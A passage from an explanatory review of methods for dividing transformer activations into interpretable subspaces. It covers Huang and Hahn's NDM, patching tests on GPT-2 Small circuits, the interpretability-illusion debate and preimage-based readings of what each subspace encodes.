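In an orthogonal partition, the relevances of all the subspaces add up to a·c, so each part of the activation's contribution counts exactly once.

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the single subspace with the highest average relevance. Its directions are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ. Suppose the first coordinate of a is 3 or −3 with equal probability, the second is uniform between 0 and 2, and the output equals the second coordinate. Then c = (0, 1). PCA chooses the first axis because its values are larger in magnitude. PRCA chooses the second axis because its eigenvalue is 2, while the first axis has eigenvalue 0.

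Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the whole space into several subspaces. To score a split, it sets negative relevances to zero and combines the rest within each subspace, giving extra weight to the activations with the highest relevance. It then combines the results across subspaces, giving extra weight to the least relevant subspaces. The best score therefore requires every subspace to be highly relevant for at least some activations. Training starts from a random orthogonal matrix and alternates between taking gradient steps and restoring orthogonality.

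If we replace c with a, whiten the activations, use one-dimensional subspaces and change one exponent in the objective, DRSA becomes a form of ICA that uses kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are.

Chormai and colleagues used four subspaces, each with a quarter of the dimensions, and trained a separate partition for each image class. For each class, they collected 10,000 activations from 500 images. In the classifier VGG16, the four subspaces for "basketball" responded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

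To measure how distinct the subspaces were, Chormai and colleagues removed the image patches most relevant to each one and tracked the fall in the output. Lower scores mean that the output fell faster. They also tested a version that used a in place of c, so it learned from activations alone:

| Network | No split | Random subspaces | Activations only | DRSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 5.97 | 4.07 | 3.20 | 2.81 |
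| NFNet-F0 | 3.75 | 3.39 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| ResNet18 | 3.60 | 3.23 | 2.40 | 2.16 |

In these three networks, activations alone gave at least two thirds of the improvement over random subspaces. When relevance was computed with Shapley value sampling instead, activations alone gave less than half of the improvement in the two versions of VGG16 tested. Activations can therefore reveal much of the structure that matters for an output, but information about the output often helps.

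A partition based on relevance depends on the chosen output, so the scores for "Paris" and "Physics" could give different subspaces. This is a drawback when the goal is a general description of a language model. NDM returns one partition for all inputs and outputs at a site, but some of its subspaces might contain only information that later layers never use.

### Training networks to detect dependence

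Huang and Hahn also tried to minimize mutual information more directly, by using a neural network to estimate it. For two subspaces X and Z with fixed dimensions, the method rests on the inequality

I(X; Z) ≥ E_joint[T(x, z)] − log E_shuffled[exp T(x, z)]

T is a neural network that takes one component from each subspace and returns a number. The joint average is over pairs x and z from the same activation, while the shuffled average takes them from two different activations chosen at random. The better T distinguishes the two kinds of pair, the closer the right-hand side can get to the true mutual information.

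For example, suppose x and z both equal the result of the same fair coin toss. If T returns 0 when they match and a very negative number when they differ, the joint average is 0. Shuffled pairs match half the time, so the second term is about −log(1/2), and the bound is about log 2, or 1 bit. A network that always returned 0 would give a bound of 0, which would not show the dependence.

Training is a minimax problem: T is trained to raise the bound, while R is trained to lower it by rotating the activations. Huang and Hahn measured mutual information separately with the KSG estimator and found that this training did not significantly reduce it. This may be because R can lower the bound either by making the subspaces more independent or by moving their dependence into a form that the current T doesn't detect.

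They then tried a simpler version, in which two networks each predict one subspace from the other and R is trained to maximize their squared errors. This worked better, but the final mutual information was still much higher than with the version of NDM that repeatedly splits the space, and training was harder.

Even with perfect networks, squared error can miss dependence between the subspaces, because it measures only how well the networks predict the average. For example, rotating the two independent coin tosses by 45 degrees puts their four points on the axes. If one coordinate is then zero, the other is equally likely to be positive or negative, and if it is not zero, the other is zero. The best prediction is zero in both cases, so the error is as large as if the coordinates were independent, although they share 1 bit of information. The objective therefore gives the wrong rotation the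 same score as the correct one.

Huang and Hahn do not name the model or activation site for these experiments. They caution that the poor results might come from training difficulty rather than the objectives. Both versions fix the dimensions in advance, so even successful training would need a rule for merging or splitting subspaces.

### A split around the predicted token

A more informal proposal starts from the model's next-token prediction. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, a preprint also presented in a forum post, divides each activation into four parts:

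1. P is the projection onto the output direction of the token that the model predicts.
2. D is the projection of the remainder onto the leading principal components across a set of prompts.
3. S is the projection of what then remains onto its own leading principal components.
4. F is everything else.

The number of dimensions in D and S comes from the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, and one dominant variance gives a ratio near 1. Guda rounds the result and keeps it between 2 and 12.

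P changes with the predicted token, so the partition is not fixed. When prompts predict different tokens, the formulas in the main text do not guarantee that the four parts are strictly orthogonal, although Guda describes them that way. All prompts share the directions for D, which can overlap with an individual prompt's predicted-token direction.

Guda tested the split on 18 language models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In the ten instruction-tuned models, D averaged about four dimensions for short questions with one-token answers, regardless of the model's width. More varied prompts gave higher participation ratios, so the size of D depends partly on the prompts. F contained about 99% or more of the dimensions, so the split leaves almost all of the space undivided.

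Guda also tested how each part affects the output by applying a fixed random rotation within it at every generation step, at a layer about 70% of the way through the network. Rotating D changed the first generated token for 64% of story prompts. Rotating S usually changed the output later, after about five tokens on average. Rotating a random 12-dimensional subspace first changed it after about 23 tokens.

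These results suggest that directions with more variance affect the output sooner, but they do not show that D and S hold separate variables. As Guda acknowledges, rotating the highest-variance directions within F had much the same effect as rotating S, so the boundaries between the subspaces divide a continuum. The random subspace is also an imperfect control because it probably contains much less of the activation's variance than D or S, so rotating it would change the activation less.

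## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the subspaces

Low mutual information between two subspaces shows that their contents vary separately in ordinary text, but later layers could still not use one of them or always use both together. To test whether the model uses them separately, researchers can change an activation in one subspace, leave the rest alone and measure how the model's output changes. Huang and Hahn did this for two tasks in GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had traced the mechanism, and for one task in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the mechanism in detail.

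### Subspace patching

Subspace patching replaces an activation's component in one subspace with its value from another input. It uses a "clean" input and a "corrupted" input that differ in one piece of information, and it takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the clean input and record the output.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and save the activation at the chosen site and token.
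3. Run it on the clean input again. At the chosen site, multiply the clean and corrupted activations by R, copy one block from the corrupted activation into the clean one, and multiply by the transpose of R. Then let the model finish from there.

The patching effect is the change in output between the first run and the third.

The three-dimensional partition from the first section splits the clean activation (5, 2, 0) into the blocks (2, 4) for the plane and (3) for the line. Suppose the corrupted activation is (2, 4, 4), with blocks (0, 0) and (6). Patching the line replaces the clean block (3) with the corrupted block (6). The patched activation has blocks (2, 4) and (6), which is (6, 4, 2) in the original coordinates. Its projection onto the plane is still (4, 0, −2), while its projection onto the line has changed from (1, 2, 2) to (2, 4, 4).

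If one subspace holds the information that differs between the inputs, patching that subspace should change the output, and patching any other should have little effect. Geiger and colleagues use the same operation in DAS, but DAS trains R so that patching produces the desired effect. NDM trains R before this test, without using the model's output.

### What the five tests change

A circuit is a set of model components, such as attention heads, that together carry out a task. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced the circuit in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Huang and Hahn's summary, the model detects the repeated name and avoids it:

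1. By the end of layer 4, attention heads have copied the first "John" to the next token, "went".
2. By the end of layer 6, heads at the second "John" have recorded where the first one was, before or after "Mary".
3. By the end of layer 8, heads have copied this position and the name "John" to the last token, "to".
4. Later heads use both to avoid "John" and copy "Mary" instead.

The other task is greater-than, which Huang and Hahn also used to compare splitting with merging. For example, if the prompt says a war began in 1732 and starts the end year with "17", the model should complete the year with a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues found in 2023 that attention heads in layers 5 to 9 copy "32" to the last token, and that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 make larger numbers more likely.

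Huang and Hahn patched at points where the model has finished writing the information but hasn't yet used it. If they had patched the previous-token information after layer 3, a head in layer 4 would have written the original value again. If they had patched it after layer 5, some heads would already have read the original value. In both cases, even the right subspace could have shown a small effect. The greater-than task meets this condition only partly, because the MLPs in layers 8 and 9 use the year before the patch, and their outputs could lie in other subspaces.

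For IOI, they corrupted the prompts in two ways. A position swap exchanges the names only in the opening clause ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"), which moves the first mention of the repeated name without changing the name. A name swap exchanges them everywhere ("When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"), which changes the repeated name but keeps its first mention in the same position. For greater-than, they replaced the last two digits of the starting year with 01.

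| Test | Activation site | Token patched | Information changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 4, post | The token after each name in the opening clause | Previous token |
| 2 | Layer 6, post | Second mention of the repeated name | Position of its first mention |
| 3 | Layer 8, post | Last token | Position of the repeated name's first mention |
| 4 | Layer 8, post | Last token | The repeated name |
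| 5 | Layer 9, post | Last token | Last two digits of the starting year |

Tests 1 to 4 measure the effect as the drop in the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John". Logits are the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports an average difference of about 3.5 on similar prompts without patching, which makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the other. Test 5 measures the drop in the total probability of all valid years. Huang and Hahn averaged each effect over 1,000 prompts with varying names, nouns, years and sentence templates.

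### Measuring concentration with the Gini coefficient

A test on GPT-2 Small produces one effect for each of 11 to 13 subspaces. To summarize how unequal these effects are, Huang and Hahn use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For effects Δ₁ to Δ_S, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

If all effects are equal, G is 0. If only one subspace has an effect, G is 1 − 1/S, which is close to 1 when there are many subspaces.

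In the greater-than test, NDM's 13 subspaces had effects of 29.7, 5.4, 1.9, 1.8, 1.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 percentage points. We can compute G as follows:

1. The effects sum to 45.0 points, so the denominator is 2 × 13 × 45.0 = 1,170.
2. The differences between all pairs, counting each pair twice, sum to 841.2 points. Pairs that include the largest effect contribute 682.2 of these.
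3. G = 841.2 / 1,170 = 0.72.

The coefficient G can be high even for a poor partition. If one subspace is huge and the others are tiny, the huge one will contain most of any effect, along with everything else the model stores. Huang and Hahn therefore also compute G after dividing each effect by the dimension of its subspace. In test 1, the original coordinates of GPT-2 Small have a coefficient of 0.33, because the 128-dimensional blocks have effects of almost 0.4 and the 32-dimensional ones less than 0.1. Dividing by dimension lowers the coefficient to 0.05, because the effect per dimension is nearly the same in every block.

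PCA could also get a misleadingly good score on this measure by concentrating most of the variance in a few small subspaces, which would then have a large effect per dimension for nearly any kind of information. Huang and Hahn therefore also divide the effects by the total variance in each subspace. NDM's greater-than result doesn't depend on concentrating variance. Two of its 32-dimensional subspaces hold about 40% of the variance, but their effects are only 1.2 and 0.7 points. The coefficient is 0.67 for effects per dimension and 0.78 for effects per unit of variance.

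Huang and Hahn compared three sets of raw effects with their coefficients and decided that a coefficient above 0.6 shows that the effect is satisfactorily concentrated, mainly in one subspace. This threshold is a rough guide. If two of 13 subspaces had equal effects and the others had none, G would be 0.85, higher than in the greater-than test. A high coefficient therefore shows that few subspaces matter, though there may be more than one.

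### How NDM compares with other partitions

Huang and Hahn compared NDM with five other partitions that they also computed without labels. One came from the directions of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they clustered by similarity and turned into orthogonal subspaces. The other four used NDM's subspace dimensions with a different rotation. Averaging the Gini coefficients over the five tests gives:

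| Partition | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| SAE-derived subspaces | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PCA, highest variance in the smallest subspaces | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| PCA, highest variance in the largest subspaces | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

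NDM clearly beats PCA, the random rotation and the original coordinates. Its lead over the SAE-derived subspaces depends on the adjustments for dimension and variance, since the raw effects are about equally concentrated. The SAE-derived partition has only seven to nine subspaces at each site, which lowers the maximum coefficient it can reach. This explains little of NDM's lead, because dividing every coefficient by its maximum only narrows the overall gap from 0.15 to 0.13.

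The two partitions do well on different tests:

| Test | NDM: raw | NDM: per dimension | NDM: per variance | SAE-derived: raw | SAE-derived: per dimension | SAE-derived: per variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
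| 5 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

NDM's best result is in test 1, which changes the previous token. Patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the logit difference by 3.60, roughly the model's entire usual preference for the correct name. Patching any other subspace had an effect of at most 0.03. NDM's coefficient was 0.89, close to the maximum of 0.91 possible with 11 subspaces.

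On raw effects, NDM has a lower coefficient than the SAE-derived partition in both test 3 (0.63 versus 0.73) and test 4 (0.50 versus 0.74). In test 4, NDM spreads the repeated name over several subspaces. Dividing the effects by subspace dimension lowers the SAE-derived partition's coefficient in this test from 0.74 to 0.31, which suggests that its subspaces with the strongest effects are also large. This adjustment is reasonable if a large subspace also holds unrelated information. But a variable with many possible values, such as a name, might need many dimensions, and the adjustment would then penalize a partition for representing it correctly.

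In test 3, which changes the position of the repeated name, one 32-dimensional subspace had an effect of 2.31, and the next two had effects of 0.78 and 0.30. But NDM's coefficient per unit of variance is only 0.38. Nearly all activations in the strongest subspace point in a similar direction, but their lengths vary and become very large at the end-of-text token. These few extreme values could inflate the subspace's variance, and dividing by that variance would then make an important subspace look unimportant.

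### Sensitivity to settings and data

Huang and Hahn chose NDM's settings using the same five tests, so 0.71 is the best of 24 overall scores, not a result on new tests. But the choice of settings doesn't explain NDM's advantage, because 22 of the 24 scores beat the SAE-derived score of 0.56. The 24 scores range from 0.52 to 0.71 and average 0.63. The SAE-derived score is also the best of 13 versions of that partition, which average about 0.45.

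More training seems to help. Doubling the merging interval, which generally lengthens training, raised the score for nine of the 12 combinations of the other settings, left two unchanged and lowered one. The gain from a larger search number depended on the merging threshold. With the longer interval, going from the smallest to the largest search number raised the score from 0.58 to 0.71 at a threshold of 0.05, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 at 0.02.

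The text used to collect activations mattered about as much. Huang and Hahn normally used MiniPile, a small and varied collection of text. When they switched to OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's own training data, the scores fell for all six settings they tried:

| Search number | Merging threshold | MiniPile | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 16,384 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
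| 81,920 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 81,920 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 409,600 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 409,600 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The decline affected only tests 2 to 5. Huang and Hahn speculate that MiniPile works better because it is more diverse. This is plausible because two variables that usually vary together in one kind of text may do so less in a broader mixture. But it also means that the partition depends on the choice of text as well as on the model. Four of the six OpenWebText scores still narrowly exceed 0.56.

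The tests cover little of what GPT-2 Small does. Four of the five use the IOI circuit, and two of those change the same information, the position of the repeated name's first mention, at different points in the circuit. Huang and Hahn report only one score for each combination of settings, so we don't know how much scores vary between training runs, and the differences among the best settings could be partly due to chance.

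### Separating memory from context in larger models

Because no comparably detailed circuits are available for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, Huang and Hahn used prompts in which two sources of knowledge conflict. One prompt falsely states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asks the model to complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can copy "Literature" from the context or recall "Physics" from training. If it uses separate mechanisms for copying and recalling, different subspaces might carry the information for each.

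They corrupted the prompts in two ways, both using made-up names:

- To disrupt recall, they replaced both mentions of the prizewinner with the same made-up name. The model has no memory of this person, but it can still copy the answer from the context.
- To disrupt copying, they replaced only the first mention. The context then describes somebody else, while the model can still recall the prizewinner's real field.

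The names came from the 927 prizewinners in RAVEL, a dataset of facts about people, places and other entities. Huang and Hahn kept the people whose field the model could correctly name, provided the answer was a single token. This left 552 people for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 719 for Gemma-2-2B. They asked GPT-4o to invent names with matching numbers of tokens, so that each token in one prompt had a counterpart in the other. They then patched one subspace at a time, at every token position.

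Without patching, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the context answer about 60% of the time. When Huang and Hahn disrupted recall by patching the whole activation after attention in layer 11, the model always chose the context answer. Patching a single 256-dimensional subspace, one-sixth of the stream, had the same effect. Patching that subspace with activations from the prompts that disrupt copying did not change how often the model gave the recalled answer. Patching a different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying.

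In Gemma-2-2B, after attention in layer 9, some subspaces also had a strong effect with one kind of corrupted prompt and almost none with the other. The random rotation, the original coordinates and both versions of PCA separated the mechanisms less well in both models. The effects of their subspaces on recall and on copying were usually correlated.

This suggests that NDM finds useful divisions in models larger than GPT-2 Small, but it doesn't show what the subspaces contain. As Huang and Hahn point out, a subspace could influence copying because it records that the name has appeared before, rather than because it holds the word "Literature". Replacing only the first mention removes this repetition, while replacing both preserves it, so a subspace that records repetition could produce the effect they found for copying.

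Huang and Hahn also caution that a good partition need not give every subspace just one role. Both mechanisms might need the person's identity, and one mechanism could use several subspaces. The result could also depend on the layer. In early layers, a subspace for the current token might affect both answers, and by later layers the model might already have chosen between them and stored the result in one subspace. Huang and Hahn chose these layers using preliminary patching experiments. For each model, they used the best of several NDM settings but didn't state how they judged the settings. The clear separation could therefore partly reflect these choices.

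All these results come from Huang and Hahn's experiments. It is unclear whether anyone has independently replicated them or applied NDM to larger models. Huang and Hahn have released their code and trained matrices, so other groups could repeat the tests.

### Could the effects be an illusion?

Patching can change the output in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use the patched subspace. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so it always equals x. Unit 1 varies with x but isn't connected to the output, and unit 2 is connected but always zero, so only unit 3 normally contributes to the output.

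Suppose x is 1, and we patch in the value for x = 5 along the diagonal between units 1 and 2, the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching unit 3 alone would give the same output. The diagonal patch works only because it uses variation in unit 1 to turn on unit 2, which is never active in normal operation, but the result makes the diagonal look as if it stores x.

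Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to find a direction for the position of the repeated name in the MLP of layer 8, which contributes little to the IOI task:

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference |
|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
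| One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |

A reduction above 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. In the MLP, patching a single direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole activation, and most of this effect depended on a component that can't influence the output by itself. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the hidden activation's dimensions have no influence of their own. Using larger subspaces doesn't prevent the illusion, which was slightly stronger with 100-dimensional subspaces. In the residual stream, the direction passed the same checks. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching there and collecting evidence beyond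 the change in output.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the term "illusion". They argue that such cases are ordinary facts about how networks represent information, and that the check can reject a direction the network uses. When they removed the part of unit 3's direction that doesn't affect the output, the patched output was only 1.8 instead of 5. But it was lower because they left the remaining vector shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1, which gives 5. The diagonal also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in this small network. Wu and colleagues are therefore right to doubt the check as a general test, though not for the reason they give. They also consider the MLP evidence weak, because patching the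 MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases.

Huang and Hahn give three reasons why their results are reliable. The main one is that NDM searches for independent subspaces, not ones that maximize patching effects. This would make the result reliable in the three-unit network. If we split the plane of units 1 and 2 along its diagonals, each coordinate determines the other, and the neighbor distances sum to about 1.41 times their total along the original axes. NDM would therefore choose the original axes, and patching either of them has no effect on the output.

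Subspaces in language models are still partly dependent on each other, because NDM merges only pairs whose estimated dependence exceeds a threshold, and its estimates tend to be too low. Patching one of two dependent subspaces can create a combination that never occurs in normal text, such as Paris in one and Japan in the other. Huang and Hahn also used patching scores to select the settings, but choosing among 24 candidates is much less likely to create an illusion than training a direction to produce the effect.

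Their second reason is that they patched the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. This is stronger evidence, particularly for test 3, which uses the same layer, token and information as the direction that passed the checks. Makelov and colleagues also confirmed that every direction at this site can affect at least one later layer. But they claim only that patching the residual stream is less prone to illusions, and a direction that later layers use for other purposes could still normally play no part in the task.

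Finally, Huang and Hahn inspected what the subspaces contain. Inspection can show that a subspace varies with the right information, but it does little to rule out an illusion, because the misleading MLP direction also varied with the position of the repeated name.

Comparing a subspace with the whole activation is more informative, since the MLP direction failed that comparison. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, intervening on the subspace for recall changed the answers exactly as intervening on the whole activation did. In test 3, patching the strongest NDM subspace lowered the logit difference by 2.31, about two-thirds of its usual value of 3.5, while patching the whole stream in Makelov and colleagues' experiment lowered it by more than 100%. This comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but neither result has the pattern that revealed the problem with the MLP direction. A more likely problem in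 test 3 is that NDM split the position information among several subspaces, since a single direction trained with DAS had a larger effect than any of them.

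## What the recovered subspaces encode

NDM doesn't label the subspaces it finds. Patching can link a subspace to a task, but only if researchers already know what information the task requires. To find out what each subspace contains, Huang and Hahn found inputs with similar activations in it and looked for what those inputs had in common. They did this for every subspace after layers 4 and 9 of GPT-2 Small, for some after layers 6 and 8, and for two in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some subspaces had a clear interpretation, but several had interpretations that overlapped, and others had no clear interpretation.

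### Reading a subspace through its preimage

The technique comes from *InversionView* (2024), by Huang, Hahn and two colleagues. The preimage of an activation is the set of inputs that produce the same or nearly the same activation. What later layers compute from the activation alone cannot depend on which of these inputs produced it. The information in the activation is therefore what all these inputs have in common.

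*InversionView* trains a second network, called a decoder, to generate inputs from the preimage. Huang and Hahn instead search a fixed collection of stored activations, which is easier to set up:

1. Run GPT-2 Small on 2,000 random texts from MiniPile, 1,000 IOI prompts and 1,000 greater-than prompts. This gives 1,178,970 activations at each site, each linked to its token and the text before it.
2. Multiply every activation by R, cut it into blocks, and store the blocks for each subspace in a separate database.
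3. Pick an activation to interpret, called the query, and take its block in one subspace.
4. Retrieve the stored blocks whose cosine similarity with the query's block is above a threshold, usually 0.85.
5. Read the texts behind the retrieved blocks and look for what they share.

A cosine similarity of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees between the two blocks.

The shared property can be hard to spot if it depends on text hundreds of tokens back, so Huang and Hahn also estimate how much each token contributes to the match. They scale the token vectors at the model's input from 10% to 100% of their size in ten steps, computing the gradient of the similarity between the resulting block and the query at each step. A token's score is its average gradient multiplied by its vector. They keep the attention weights fixed, so the scores highlight what attention heads copied but not why.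 They advise caution with these scores, which usually concentrate too heavily on the most recent token.

### Why search one subspace at a time

A search in the whole space would retrieve only inputs that match the query in every respect. Suppose the query is the token "a" at position 118, after "under", in a text about licences. Each of the 2,000 MiniPile texts has at most one token at position 118, so if 2% of tokens are "a", about 40 texts have "a" there, and probably none of them also matches the previous word and the topic. A search for position alone can use every text long enough to have a token at position 118.

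Large components can also hide small ones. Suppose every activation has a component of length 10 in subspace A and one of length 2 in subspace B. If two activations have a similarity of 0.95 in A and 0 in B, their joint similarity is (100 × 0.95 + 4 × 0) / 104 = 0.91. They pass the threshold despite having no similarity in B. Huang and Hahn point out that this matters because attention heads usually work in small subspaces, so B could be what some head reads.

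### Four readings of one token

The "a" in the first section comes from a text with the words "copyrighted work under a different licence". Reading the neighboring tokens in the same four subspaces shows whether each subspace keeps its role from one token to the next:

| Token | Subspace 2 | Subspace 6 | Subspace 7 | Subspace 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under | "under" | "copyrighted" and "work" | Position about 117 | Software licences, permission |
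| a | "a" | "under" | Position about 118 | Licences, permission |
| different | "different" | "a" | Position about 119 | Software development |
| licence | "licence" | "different" | Not shown | Not shown |

Subspace 2 tracks the current token, and subspace 6 tracks the previous one. For position, Huang and Hahn also used tokens much later in other texts as queries and retrieved inputs from around positions 384 and 565. Raising the threshold to 0.99 further narrowed the range of retrieved positions, so the threshold partly determines how precise an interpretation looks. For topic, queries from two unrelated texts retrieved detailed descriptions of medical or physical processes in one case and online advertisements in the other.

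Two entries in the table needed a lower similarity threshold. For "licence" in subspace 2, too few inputs passed 0.85, so Huang and Hahn lowered the threshold to 0.75. They suggest that the subspace contains more than the current token there. For "under" in subspace 6, they lowered it to 0.7 and found some inputs with "work" among the preceding tokens and others with "COPYRIGHT". They concluded that the subspace holds both words, and a simple calculation supports this. If the two words contribute orthogonal vectors u and v of equal length, the similarity between u + v and u alone is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so an input with only one of the words would fail at 0.85 and just pass at 0.7.

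### The subspaces after layer 4

Huang and Hahn number the subspaces from 0, starting with the largest:

| Subspace | Dimensions | Reading after layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | Local context: the current word or phrase |
| 1 | 128 | Local context: the current token in finer detail |
| 2 | 96 | Local context: almost only the exact current token |
| 3 | 96 | Local context |
| 4 | 64 | Whether the current token is a repeat |
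| 5 | 64 | Local context |
| 6 | 64 | Previous token, with almost nothing about the current one |
| 7 | 32 | Position in the text |
| 8 | 32 | Topic or main object described |
| 9 | 32 | No clear reading |
| 10 | 32 | No clear reading |

"Local context" here usually means the last one or two tokens. The five subspaces with this label together have 512 of the 768 dimensions, so one general description applies to two-thirds of the space.

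The readings do show some differences among the five subspaces. At one occurrence of "John", for example, subspace 1 encoded the exact name. Subspace 0 encoded that the token was a first name and that the context contained more than one name, but not which name the token was. In the phrase "for a while", subspace 0 encoded "for" at the first token and "a" at the second, but the whole phrase at the third. Huang and Hahn checked this by looking at more inputs and varying the threshold. They describe it as a kind of "internal tokenization", in which the model sometimes combines several tokens into one unit.

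Even so, subspaces that all depend on the current token can't be independent of each other. The merging rule helps explain why NDM keeps them separate. Two 128-dimensional subspaces merge only if their estimated mutual information reaches 10.24 nats, and the current token has less entropy than this because a few tokens are very common in ordinary text. Even if subspaces 0 and 1 both identified the current token exactly, that alone would not make NDM merge them.

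### A subspace with two kinds of content

Subspace 4 encodes different information depending on the input. When the current token is fairly uncommon and has appeared before, its block resembles those of other repeated tokens. For example, a repeated "water" matched different words that were also repeated. For other inputs, the blocks group by current token instead. Huang and Hahn found this for "above", and for "ac" in a text where it had not occurred before.

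They give two possible explanations. The subspace might hold the current token by default, which the model overwrites when it detects a repeat. Alternatively, NDM might have failed to separate a subspace for repetition from one for the current token. The first explanation fits the idea of a feature group, because the subspace would hold either a token's identity or the repetition signal but not both. The second is also plausible, because NDM must have formed the 64-dimensional subspace 4 by merging two 32-dimensional units. We can't tell from the readings alone which explanation is right.

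A repetition signal would be useful to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. For example, after "A B … A", such a head copies B. Huang and Hahn suggest that subspace 4 might help activate these heads in later layers.

### Induction output and the subspaces after layer 9

After layer 6, the subspace with the strongest effect in the second patching test appears to contain the token that induction heads copied. In one preimage the copied token was "ay", and in another it was a comma. This is consistent with the test result, because swapping the names in "When Mary and John went to the store" changes the token after "John" from "went" to "and", so the copied token also indicates John's position.

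Huang and Hahn chose these two examples deliberately, because the subspace often contains something else. When no induction takes place, it contains more about the current token, much as the repetition subspace does after layer 4. For many other queries, the database had too few similar activations to show what the subspace contained.

The partition after layer 9 has 13 subspaces:

| Subspace | Dimensions | Reading after layer 9 |
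|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | Local context |
| 1 | 96 | Local context |
| 2 | 96 | Local context |
| 3 | 64 | Local context |
| 4 | 64 | Induction output |
| 5 | 64 | Topic or main object described |
| 6 | 64 | Syntactic role of the current token |
| 7 | 32 | Position in the text |
| 8 | 32 | Local context |
| 9 to 12 | 32 each | No clear reading |

Huang and Hahn's written summary lists 32 dimensions for subspace 6, but their table of patching effects lists 64. The subspace dimensions add up to 768 only if subspace 6 has 64.

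The local-context subspaces tend to cover longer spans than they do after layer 4, such as a whole sub-clause. The syntactic subspace encodes, for example, whether a token is the subject or whether it starts or ends a clause, although its categories do not always match those of human grammar. No subspace mainly encodes the previous token any more.

The induction-output subspace had by far the largest effect in the greater-than test. The prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" is itself an induction pattern, since "32" followed the first "17". In other texts, the same subspace held copied tokens such as "10" and "ant". In one case it seemed to hold a mixture of "activities" and "performance", both possible nouns to follow "the". An input with only one of the two words was not close to the query. Four greater-than prompts had the same starting year as a query, ending in 79,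 but were not close enough to it, so the subspace also contains some other information.

### Subspaces with no clear reading

After layer 4, almost all activations in subspace 9 point in a similar direction, but their lengths vary from about 10 to 50 in the examples Huang and Hahn show. The length is almost always small in the middle of a multi-token word, and it reaches about 2,000 at the end-of-text token. Huang and Hahn could not say with confidence what determines it. Subspace 10 after layer 4 shows the same pattern less often. Subspace 10 after layer 9, which is a different subspace, also shows it.

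Cosine similarity can't reveal information of this kind because it ignores length. Two blocks of lengths 10 and 50 in the same direction have a similarity of 1, so nearly the whole database falls into every preimage and the retrieved inputs have nothing in common. Small differences in direction are also lost. The blocks (30, 5) and (30, −5) have opposite second coordinates, but their similarity is about 0.95. Searching by Euclidean distance, which NDM uses in training, would separate such blocks.

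One such subspace, the 32-dimensional one after layer 8, had the strongest effect in the third patching test, so it carries the position of the repeated name in IOI prompts. It would have seemed uninformative from reading alone. Huang and Hahn suggest that it could be part of a more general signal for which parts of the context later heads should ignore.

The four unread subspaces after layer 9 have 17% of the dimensions but about 43% of the variance. Much of this variance might come from rare tokens. If the end-of-text token's activation has a length of about 2,000 there too, one such token in every 1,000 would add a variance of about 4,000, roughly the total for subspace 10. In that case, the variance would be a poor measure of how much information these subspaces carry on ordinary tokens.

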